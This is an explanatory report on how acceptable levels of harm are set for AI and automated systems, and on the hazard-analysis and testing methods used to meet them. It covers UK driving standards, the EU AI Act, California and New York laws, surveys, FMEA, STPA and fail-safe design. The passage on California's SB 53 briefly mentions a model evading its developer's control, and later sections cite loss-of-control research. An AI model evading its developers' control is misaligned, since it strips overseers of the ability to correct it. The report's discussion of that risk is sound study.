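The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads become safer overall. The government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles. The consultation closes on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

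The UK standard of a careful and competent driver is higher than that of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and impaired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of the distance but have 40 of the crashes. The other drivers have 60 crashes over the remaining nine tenths, or about 67 over the full distance. A self-driving car that had 80 crashes over that distance would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the UK standard.

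In practice, nobody will make that calculation before a vehicle goes on the road. The UK government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, crash rates vary between types of road, local police data can be unreliable, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is authorized. The draft principles therefore describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

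These are good reasons not to demand a number before authorization, but they are weaker grounds for having no target in the yearly safety review that the Act also requires, since data will have accumulated by then. The government also assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. It admits that self-driving vehicles may bring different risks, and a vehicle could pass every test of ordinary good driving and still fail in a way no human would.

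The British government rejected a standard higher than that of a competent and careful driver, partly because nobody has defined one and partly because it expects extra requirements to delay vehicles that would make roads safer. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same benchmark, so a stricter British rule would put extra demands on manufacturers.

The comparison is harder to apply outside driving. NIST asks for a human baseline when AI takes over human work, but notes that this is difficult because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. It is also unclear what to compare a chatbot with when someone asks it about chest pain at night, since the alternative might be a doctor, a search engine or no help at all.

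### Benefit weighed against risk

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance but gives no values. If a residual risk doesn't meet those criteria and further safeguards aren't practicable, they may still accept it if they show that the medical benefits outweigh it. They must also judge the residual risks together.

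Suppose an AI system reads scans from 10,000 older patients. It finds 20 cancers that doctors would have missed, and its false alarms lead to three serious injuries from needless biopsies. Most people would accept that trade. Among 10,000 healthy young adults, the same system might find one extra cancer and also cause three serious injuries, which is much harder to justify. The injury rate is the same in both groups, so if the threshold weighs harm against benefit, a change in the defined conditions can make a safe system unacceptable.

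Weighing benefit against risk works fairly well in medicine because the same patient usually gets both. It works less well for a delivery robot, whose benefits go to the customer and the company while passers-by bear the risk.

### Severity triggers in law

Some AI laws specify how bad a harm must be before a duty applies, without limiting how often it may happen. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.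 Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, but the law lets them decide what probability is tolerable.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and amendments in 2026 lowered it to California's figure. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike aviation regulators, neither state derived its number from accident data.

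The European Union's AI Act has a much lower trigger. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The low trigger suits the Act's purpose of making companies report harm so that authorities can learn from it. California's higher trigger covers disasters so severe that society can't rely on learning from them after they happen.

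### Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act also requires an explicit decision about residual risk. Article 9(5) obliges providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is judged acceptable (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, *Acceptable Misalignment*, 2026). High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that act as safety components in regulated products.

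The overall judgment matters because small risks add up. If a machine has 20 hazards and each injures someone once in 50 years, every hazard may look acceptable alone, but together they injure someone every two and a half years.

Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then add safeguards against the remaining risks and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They have to consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a warehouse worker riding on a robot. "Technically feasible" is stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it doesn't mention cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, which restores some flexibility.

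The article doesn't specify who judges the risk or by what standard. Van Lier and colleagues criticize both the Act and the NIST framework for not defining "acceptable". Since the provider runs the risk management process, it makes the first judgment. Unlike the NIST framework, the Act requires the provider to make this judgment, and a regulator can later disagree with it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

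### One system, several verdicts

Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot for health advice, and that bad advice gives each of them a 1 in a million chance of dying in a given year. The expected number of deaths is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 a year

Whether this is acceptable depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk, 1 in a million per person per year | On the line |
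| Human comparison, if the same people would otherwise get advice that kills 2 in a million | Passes, with 1,000 fewer deaths a year |
| California's trigger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Not reached, because the deaths are separate. Bad medical advice isn't on the law's list of conduct either |
| EU definition of a serious incident | Met about 1,000 times a year |
| An invented cap of 100 deaths a year for any one product | Fails by a factor of ten |

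HSE meant its figures for workplaces and their neighbors. If a factory exposes 5,000 people to a 1 in a million annual risk of death, it kills one person every 200 years on average, and a regulator can reasonably give priority to other risks. The same individual risk across a billion users would kill about 1,000 people a year, which is a public health problem.

The total also doesn't show whether the deaths are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose that the chatbot is normally harmless, but each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a faulty update kills 100,000 users before anyone notices. The expected toll is still 1,000 a year and each user's risk is still 1 in a million. HSE's separate criterion for such disasters is that an accident at a single site that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. The faulty update is 50 times as likely as that. In *Actionable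 Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) warned NIST that risks to individuals can become catastrophic in both ways, through "accumulation or correlation".

A widely used AI system needs at least three limits: on the risk to each person, on total harm and on the worst single event. If a company publishes only a rate per conversation or per mile, readers can't work out the rest without knowing how many people use the system and how its failures are linked.

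### How safe the public wants machines to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, reports one of the few surveys directly about how much safer than people a machine should be. The researchers asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving vehicles or human drivers, then compared the levels that equal shares of people accepted for each. People would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of the current one. The answers were hypothetical, and few people had ridden in a driverless taxi at the time.

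More recent British research reports people's reasons for their views on how safe self-driving vehicles should be, but not how many times safer than human drivers they want them to be. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) drew on six workshops with 84 drivers and non-drivers in a city, a smaller city and a rural area. Most participants found the average driver too low a standard, and one said that AI should beat the top 5% of drivers. Another argued for leniency because society doesn't ban every human driver after one accident. Many found the "careful and competent" standard vague, and support for it grew when they saw a chart that placed it well above average driving, so it is hard to tell how much of that support was due to the chart. The report gives no percentages because the sample wasn't representative.

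The highest demand comes from Australia. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. Survey respondents can ask for airline safety without giving anything up, and most probably didn't have that rate in mind. The "4,000 times" in the title is also less certain than it looks, because it compares an accident record with forecasts of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

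Noetel's questions about trade-offs are more informative because respondents had to weigh safety against other benefits. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human life. These answers suggest that many people want severe risks kept very low even if that means delaying or giving up large benefits, although a delay in a questionnaire is easier to accept than a real one.

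American polls mostly measure comfort and belief. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of US adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US adult citizens, 61% chose a car driven by an average person and 11% chose a driverless car. The question was probably about which is safer today, because the next one was about which would be safer to ride in 50 years from now. Neither poll measured what level of safety would change people's minds. If most people think an average driver is safer, a company that meets a "twice as safe" threshold may still not persuade them.

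### The developer, the regulator or the people exposed

Judged by knowledge, developers have the best claim to decide how much harm is acceptable. They know how the system fails, can change a limit quickly when the evidence changes, and could lose customers and lawsuits if they set it badly. Texas goes partway toward letting developers decide. It requires authorization for automated vehicles but lets companies certify for themselves that they meet the requirements, according to *Poll*, a report by the television station FOX 4.

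Understanding how a system fails isn't enough to decide how many failures other people should accept, and the developer gains from a loose limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest average, -1.43, while the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process averaged +1.54. The British workshop participants were also wary of letting developers set their own standards, and only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. AI developers' own safety frameworks have done little to help, since they tend to use words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity.

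Regulators can consider people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and they can hold competing companies to the same limit. But they depend on developers for much of their evidence, and they have interests of their own. The UK government, for example, weighed early deployment and international alignment when it chose its driving standard. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues also opposed governments setting thresholds alone, though much more mildly (-0.42). They preferred that several parties be involved and that thresholds be ones outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

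These averages should be read with some caution. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network of the OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, and fewer than half took part. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies. The researchers also did not ask whether thresholds are desirable, and acknowledge that this may have implied that they are.

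The people exposed to the risk have the strongest moral claim to decide how much harm is acceptable, because they are the ones who could be hurt. In a University of Texas at Austin survey, three in four Americans said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. But exposed people disagree. In the British workshops, most drivers thought that human drivers were generally careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. If everyone exposed had a veto, hardly any machine would run, including machines that save lives. Suppose that self-driving cars are ready to take over a tenth of the driving in a country with 2,000 road deaths a year, and that they would halve the deaths on those trips from 200 to 100. Each year spent waiting for a safer model would mean 100 more deaths.

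The most defensible arrangement is for a public body to set the limit after hearing from the people exposed, for developers to supply the evidence, and for an independent party to check it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has worked roughly like this for decades. It published its first account of tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, although some people objected that public discussion would only stir up worries. HSE replied that many people were already worried and that the public ought to have an accurate account. When it later extended the approach to other industries, it received more than 150 responses to its draft, none of which identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. However, people who answer a regulator's consultation are unlikely to be typical of those who live next to a chemical plant.

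### Acceptance and acceptability

Public consent doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable either. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. A survey can measure whether people put up with a risk, but whether they should have to is an ethical judgment. People may accept a risk because nobody told them about it or because they have no realistic alternative, as when a warehouse worker needs the job. They may also reject an ethically acceptable risk, as some of the 71% who are uncomfortable with driverless cars may be doing.

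The road deaths above show why a good average isn't enough. Suppose that 150 of the 200 people who died were in cars and 50 were pedestrians, and that with self-driving cars the figures are 40 and 60. Deaths have halved, but ten more pedestrians die each year so that people in cars can be safer. Most car users might accept this. The UK's draft principles would probably rule it out, since under them vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

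*Acceptable Misalignment* applies this distinction to robots that go on learning after their release. Van Lier and colleagues argue that designers can never fully align such a robot with human values. People disagree about who should choose the values and which ones to choose, values change, and nobody can encode them completely. Some harmful behavior will therefore remain, and even a closely aligned robot might learn something intolerable. In their view, designers should stop treating maximum alignment as the goal and ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. They give three conditions:

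- The risk is limited. This depends on likelihood and severity, but also on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small harms accumulate.
- The risk is justified. Someone must be able to defend it publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress.
- The assessment is modifiable, because conditions change. Their example is playground equipment, which has begun to burn children as summers get hotter.

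One proposal is to introduce robots in stages. Developers would first test a robot and make its appearance match its abilities, so that people can anticipate what it will do. A group of experts and stakeholders would then decide whether the residual risk in a particular setting is acceptable, unacceptable or fixable. The robot would next work in an organization such as a museum or hospital, where several people can oversee it, before entering private homes.

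The argument is strongest on whether a risk is justified, which none of the numerical thresholds covers. A risk of 1 in a million can still be unfair if it always falls on the night cleaners. The argument is weaker as a guide to decisions, because van Lier and colleagues give no figures and no rule for what happens when the expert group disagrees. They also leave open who would oversee the stages and whether the approach works for systems without bodies, such as chatbots.

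The ability to change a threshold can also be abused. A manufacturer whose robot exceeds a harm threshold could raise the threshold and call this a reassessment. Changing a threshold should therefore require, for example, a dated reason, new evidence and the agreement of someone who doesn't profit from the change.

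## Analysis at the design stage: operating conditions, hazards and safeguards

A limit on harm doesn't help designers much until they know what could cause the harm. They have no injury data before the system is used, so they reason from the design. They write down the conditions in which people will use the system, look for hazards in those conditions, and then choose safeguards.

### Three ways to write defined conditions

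Makers of automated vehicles call their defined conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, the *operational design domain*. A robotaxi company might limit its cars to mapped city streets, at no more than 60 km/h, in rain no heavier than 5 mm an hour. The car can check these conditions with its map, speedometer and rain sensor, and can pull over when one stops holding. The company can also test every combination of conditions. Four types of road, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four speed bands make 240 combinations, few enough to drive test miles in each. But the domain describes the setting and not everything that can happen in it, such as a mattress falling off a truck, which is possible in any of the 240 combinations.

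US medical device regulators use *indications for use*, which state the disease or condition a device is meant for and the intended patients. Software that detects cancer on lung scans might be indicated for use in adults over 50, as a second reader alongside a radiologist. The software can check the patient's age, but only the hospital can tell whether the radiologist looked at the scan. US doctors may also legally use a device outside its indication. The indication therefore restricts the manufacturer's claims more than it restricts how the device is used.

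Developers of general-purpose AI models publish usage policies, which are mostly lists of things users may not do, such as building weapons or harassing people. Unlike an operational design domain, which permits only what it lists, a usage policy permits everything it doesn't prohibit, so a claim of safety under it has to cover every use that nobody thought to ban. The model also can't check most of the conditions. If a user asking about a fatal dose claims to be a nurse, the model has only that claim to go on. And with hundreds of millions of users, almost any use is foreseeable. Some users will certainly ask about drug doses, so the developer can hardly claim that it didn't expect such questions.

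Developers can reply that the model needs no single set of conditions, because each deployment can have its own. A hospital that builds a dosing program on a general-purpose model can name the drugs, the wards and the staff who may use it. US bank supervision takes a similar approach. The OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, lists "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" as the first component in a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI.

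The reply works well for hospitals and banks. It works much less well for deployments such as public chatbots, where anyone can ask about anything. Even a hospital needs to know where the model becomes unreliable, but the developer may never have tested it on drug doses.

### Foreseeable misuse

Foreseeable misuse is use the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behavior. For example, drivers read their phones while the car steers itself, and nurses copy yesterday's weight into a patient's chart because the scale is at the other end of the ward. Neither group means any harm, and a designer who spent a day on the ward would probably see nurses copying the weight.

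A maker can change the design to allow for unsafe behavior by users, or it can write a condition that forbids it. Writing the condition is much cheaper, which is why critics object that narrow conditions shift blame to users. If the manual requires drivers to watch the road at all times, any crash in which the driver looked away falls outside the defined conditions and does not count against the maker's claim of safety.

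*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) shows how blaming the user can miss the cause of a problem. Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals held up in the real aircraft. The university could have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals. The cause was the simulator's software, which didn't show the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and for longer. A rule against braking too hard would have blamed them without fixing the software.

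A maker can also have an honest reason to state narrow operating conditions. If it has tested its robot only on dry floors, it should say so rather than claim more than it knows. A fair test of a condition is whether people can keep to it. For example, a pharmacist who has to check 400 computer-generated doses in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes three minutes, the pharmacist can't properly check every dose, and a safety claim that depends on those checks is unfounded.

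### Starting from the components

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of a system and asks how each could fail. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, set out five steps:

1. Divide the system into components.
2. Write down the function of each component.
3. List the ways each one could fail, with causes and effects.
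4. Score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for probability and for detection, and multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 125.
5. Choose countermeasures.

Take an invented dosing assistant, an AI program that reads a patient's weight, blood tests and current drugs from the hospital's records and recommends a dose. A doctor approves the dose and an infusion pump delivers it. Part of its FMEA might look like this:

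| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the scale | Sends pounds instead of kilograms | Dose more than twice too high | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Link to the laboratory | Delivers a kidney test a day late | Drug builds up in the blood | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Screen | Freezes | Doctor works out the dose by hand | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

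A high detection score here means that the failure is hard to notice, as is conventional. Sulaman and colleagues print a reversed scale, which gives 5 to causes that existing controls will almost certainly catch. Multiplying scores from that scale would push the best-controlled failures up the list.

The late kidney test ranks above the mix-up of units, even though the mix-up is more likely to kill. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2, and the product of the scores has no exact meaning. NIST's rule that risks of death or serious injury come first is a useful check on the resulting order.

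FMEA also considers one cause at a time. To analyze combinations of causes, engineers use fault tree analysis, which *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes as working down from an unwanted event to the sets of basic faults that could produce it. A fatal overdose might require a wrong recommendation, a doctor who doesn't notice it and a pump with no upper limit, all together. If the hospital fixes any one of these, that combination can no longer cause a fatal overdose.

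Both methods look for things that break, so they miss many problems with software. The *STPA Handbook* describes how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the landing legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could cut the engines, but they also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements. The engines shut down 40 meters above the surface, even though the sensors and the software had both behaved as designed.

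### Starting from unsafe control actions

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this sort, and later refined it with John Thomas. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. Analysts look for actions by the controller that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Thomas (2020) gives four steps in *STPA Introduction*, and all of them can be applied to the dosing assistant.

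The analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. The loss they want to prevent is the death or injury of a patient. The hazard is that a patient receives a dose outside the safe range for their present condition. The corresponding constraint is that no patient may receive such a dose.

They then draw the control structure. The assistant recommends a dose to the doctor, the doctor orders it from the pump, and the pump delivers it to the patient. Feedback goes up through blood tests and monitors. The drawing can also include the hospital's managers, who decide how many patients each doctor has, and the developer, who sends updates.

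In the third step they go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways, which apply to "recommend a dose" as follows:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The assistant recommends no reduction after the patient's kidneys begin to fail |
| Given when unsafe | It recommends a full dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing |
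| Too early, too late or out of order | It recommends the next dose before the latest blood test arrives |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It goes on recommending the infusion after the drug has reached its target level |

Each entry needs to state the circumstances, because whether an action is dangerous can depend on when it is taken. A slide deck from IPA, Japan's information technology promotion agency, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose computer must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.

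The last step is to work out why an unsafe action might occur. Thomas notes that accidents often happen when the controller's model of the process is wrong. For example, the assistant may have a normal kidney test from 6 a.m. for a patient who got worse at noon. Or the doctor may assume that the assistant checks for allergies, while its designers assumed that the doctor would. No component fails in either case, and the FMEA table above would have no row for the second one.

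*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, includes a fifth step, in which the analysts turn the scenarios into requirements. One requirement might be that the assistant give no recommendation for any drug that leaves the body through the kidneys if the last kidney test is more than six hours old. Another might be that it list on screen the checks it has not made.

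Learned behavior makes the later steps harder. Designers can trace an ordinary program's unsafe action to a line of code or a missing requirement, but a neural network has no such line. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extended version of STPA that also analyzes decisions made during development. This would include, for example, someone's choice of training data with few patients over 150 kilograms. In the paper's own comparison, ordinary STPA took less time but found only some of the hazards that the extended version found.

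Researchers have also started to apply the method to the most capable general-purpose models, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes. The companies that build those models seem to be behind on hazard analysis. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that all of them had published safety frameworks but that none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards.

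### Harm without any fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It addresses harm that occurs while everything works as designed, and complements an older standard, ISO 26262, on electrical and electronic faults. For example, a camera with no fault may still be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Under ISO 21448, this is a safety problem for the designer to solve. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

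The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Designers reduce the set of known hazardous situations by improving the system or restricting its use. For example, a carmaker could add radar or exclude low sun from the operational design domain. Designers search for unknown hazardous situations through analysis, simulation and a lot of driving. This approach suits AI well because many of its errors involve no fault in the ordinary sense. But nobody can count the unknown situations, so designers must use judgment to decide when to stop searching.

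### How much the methods miss

Leveson claims in the *STPA Handbook* that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent evidence is more mixed.

Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22, but only 13 were the same, so FMEA missed nine that STPA found and STPA missed eight that FMEA found. STPA was better at explaining what could cause each hazard, which is closer to Leveson's claim. But a different researcher carried out each analysis, so some of the difference may be due to the researchers rather than the methods.

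*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) differs from the handbook on how much effort STPA takes. In that experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and also the slowest. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also calls it labor-intensive and says it needs experts. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis for software-heavy systems. STPA is probably the better choice for AI if a team has time for only one method, but the collision study is a good reason to use two.

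The overlap in that study also allows a rough estimate of what both methods missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the hazards, the same arithmetic gives

21 × 22 ÷ 13 ≈ 36

The two analyses found 30 different hazards between them, and their overlap suggests that about six more escaped both. The true number missed is likely higher, because the estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both analysts will have found the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap. The estimate also doesn't cover hazards that no analyst would have thought of with either method.

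### The order of safeguards

Safety engineers have a standard order for dealing with an identified hazard: remove it if possible, then add protection against what is left, and only then inform the user. The EU's AI Act follows much the same order.

The hospital might remove a hazard by supplying a drug only in bags too small to hold a fatal dose, so that even a wrong recommendation can't make a single bag fatal. A pump that won't deliver any dose above a fixed limit is protection, because the wrong recommendation still occurs but doesn't reach the patient. An on-screen message to "check kidney function" is information. The order also applies to software without a pump. An AI agent without permission to delete patient records can't delete them, whatever instructions it receives.

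Warnings come last because each one works only if someone reads it, understands it and has time to act. They also don't reach the patient, who bears the risk. Suppose the assistant makes 100 dangerous recommendations a year and the pump's limit stops 90 of them. A warning that doctors heed 70% of the time would stop 70 on its own. If the two safeguards work independently, three recommendations get past both. The limit will probably work as well next year, but the warning will probably work less well as doctors get used to dismissing it.

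Makers don't always remove a hazard, mainly because doing so usually has drawbacks. Smaller bags have to be changed more often, and each change is a chance for a new mistake. A model that refuses every question about drugs avoids giving a bad dose but can't help a parent who has lost the leaflet. For some residual risks, warnings are the only safeguard left, so makers still have to write them well.

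### Failing safely

The design will not eliminate every hazard, so the system also needs a way to fail without hurting anyone. The right way depends on what the system is doing when it fails. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but if a pump suddenly stops delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, the patient could die.

NIST is planning another profile to supplement its framework, for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the concept note NIST released for the profile in April, lists eight examples of AI systems with features that can make them more trustworthy. Several of these features let the systems fail safely.

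One example is plant monitoring that checks for changes "outside verified regions of validity". The detector compares new inputs with those engineers have tested the system on and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Because unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a group of hospitals sends the dosing assistant 10,000 requests a day, ten of them unlike anything in its training data. If the detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, staff get about 209 alarms a day, of which 200 are false. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs. The assistant can also give a wrong answer to a familiar-looking input, which the detector is not designed to flag.

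*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) argues that anyone who builds AI into a safety-related system must plan how to detect and handle unreliable behavior. This is hardest in a real emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI in infrastructure struggles with cascading failures and crises that go beyond its training assumptions, so they want such systems to have only bounded autonomy.

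The concept note also mentions robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensors and "redundant safety systems". Redundancy helps only to the extent that the backups fail independently. If two scanners each miss one person in 20 and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in 400, but the second scanner adds nothing if both miss the same crouching people. Two copies of one AI model are an extreme case, since they will normally make the same mistakes.

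The *STPA Handbook* describes a 2013 incident in which lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned on an aircraft. A separate system was supposed to clear the smoke by opening valves, but the malfunction had also shut down the unit that powered them. Redundancy can also add faults. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the part that managed the two versions.

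Graceful degradation means losing some functions while keeping the essential ones. The concept note gives the example of an optimization system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" and alerts human supervisors. If the dosing assistant lost its laboratory link, it could recommend only drugs that don't depend on the kidneys. Someone has to decide beforehand which functions are essential. PCAST's *Cyber Physical Resilience*, a report by scientists who advise the US president, recommended minimum delivery goals for infrastructure services in general, and AI systems could have similar minimums. Graceful degradation makes testing harder, because an assistant with five data feeds, each of which can be up or down, has 32 possible states. A hospital may discover only in an emergency that the assistant doesn't work in one of them.

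A fallback state is where the system ends up if it can't continue. The concept note suggests "deterministic fail-safe controllers", simple programs that always do the same thing in the same situation. They are much easier to check than a neural network, but what they always do in a given situation can still be wrong. For example, aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, while the plane is in the air. When a Tupolev landed very softly in Moscow in 2012, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed blocked on the ground.

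The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner, which instead pushed the plane forward until it hit a highway embankment. A person can rescue a system only if they understand its state and have time to act. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 70 meters in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. Staffing matters too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to displace workers in infrastructure gradually, which would leave fewer chances to step in or reverse course. An electricity company that counts on its control room staff as a safeguard should therefore record how many people that requires and what they need to be able to do by hand.

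### The state of the infrastructure profile

NIST had not published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. In its *Concept Note*, the web page for the project, the agency invites people to join a mailing list and a community of interest but gives no date for a draft. NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the concept note after an update on September 30, 2026.

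The two-page concept note was not meant to settle details, but a draft will have to. The draft should specify which failures the backups must not share to count as "redundant", and what minimum level of service "gracefully" requires. The most useful part of the note may be the plan to help infrastructure operators pass their requirements to developers and suppliers, because a water company usually can't test a model's limits itself. Pendleton and colleagues argue that safeguards have to come soon, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changing it becomes too expensive.

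### Calculated rates and real ones

Even a thorough analysis can only estimate the rate of harm, and the estimate is no better than its assumptions. The manufacturer of the aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent, or release hot gas, once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

Some assumed figures show how far off the calculation was. If 50 aircraft had each flown ten hours a day, the fleet would have flown 7,000 hours in those two weeks. At the calculated rate, the expected number of events is 0.0007, and the chance of two or more is about

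0.0007² ÷ 2 ≈ 1 in 4 million

Bad luck on that scale is much harder to believe than a mistake in the analysis.

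## How much failure-free operation proves a low rate of harm

A manufacturer that doubts its calculations can run the system and count the injuries. A short test often produces none, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. A robot that injures someone once every 100,000 hours on average is still more likely than not to complete a 60,000-hour test without injuring anyone.

### The bound for zero injuries

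Suppose that the probability of an injury is p in every hour of operation and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. One hour passes without an injury with probability 1 − p, and n hours in a row do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the n that brings this down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. It gives the 300,000 injury-free hours required for the warehouse robot's tolerance of one injury per 100,000 hours. The same formula applies to miles, patients or conversations.

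The 95% means that a robot that exceeds the tolerance will fail the test at least 19 times in 20. It doesn't mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being within the tolerance, because that chance also depends on how likely the robot was to be within it before the test. For example, if a company tested only robots that exceed the tolerance, any robot that passed would still exceed it.

If an injury occurs during the test, the robots can still pass, but they need more hours: about 474,000 in total with one injury and about 630,000 with two. Even a robot with half the tolerated injury rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without causing an injury.

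### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the required distance falls to about 64 million miles.

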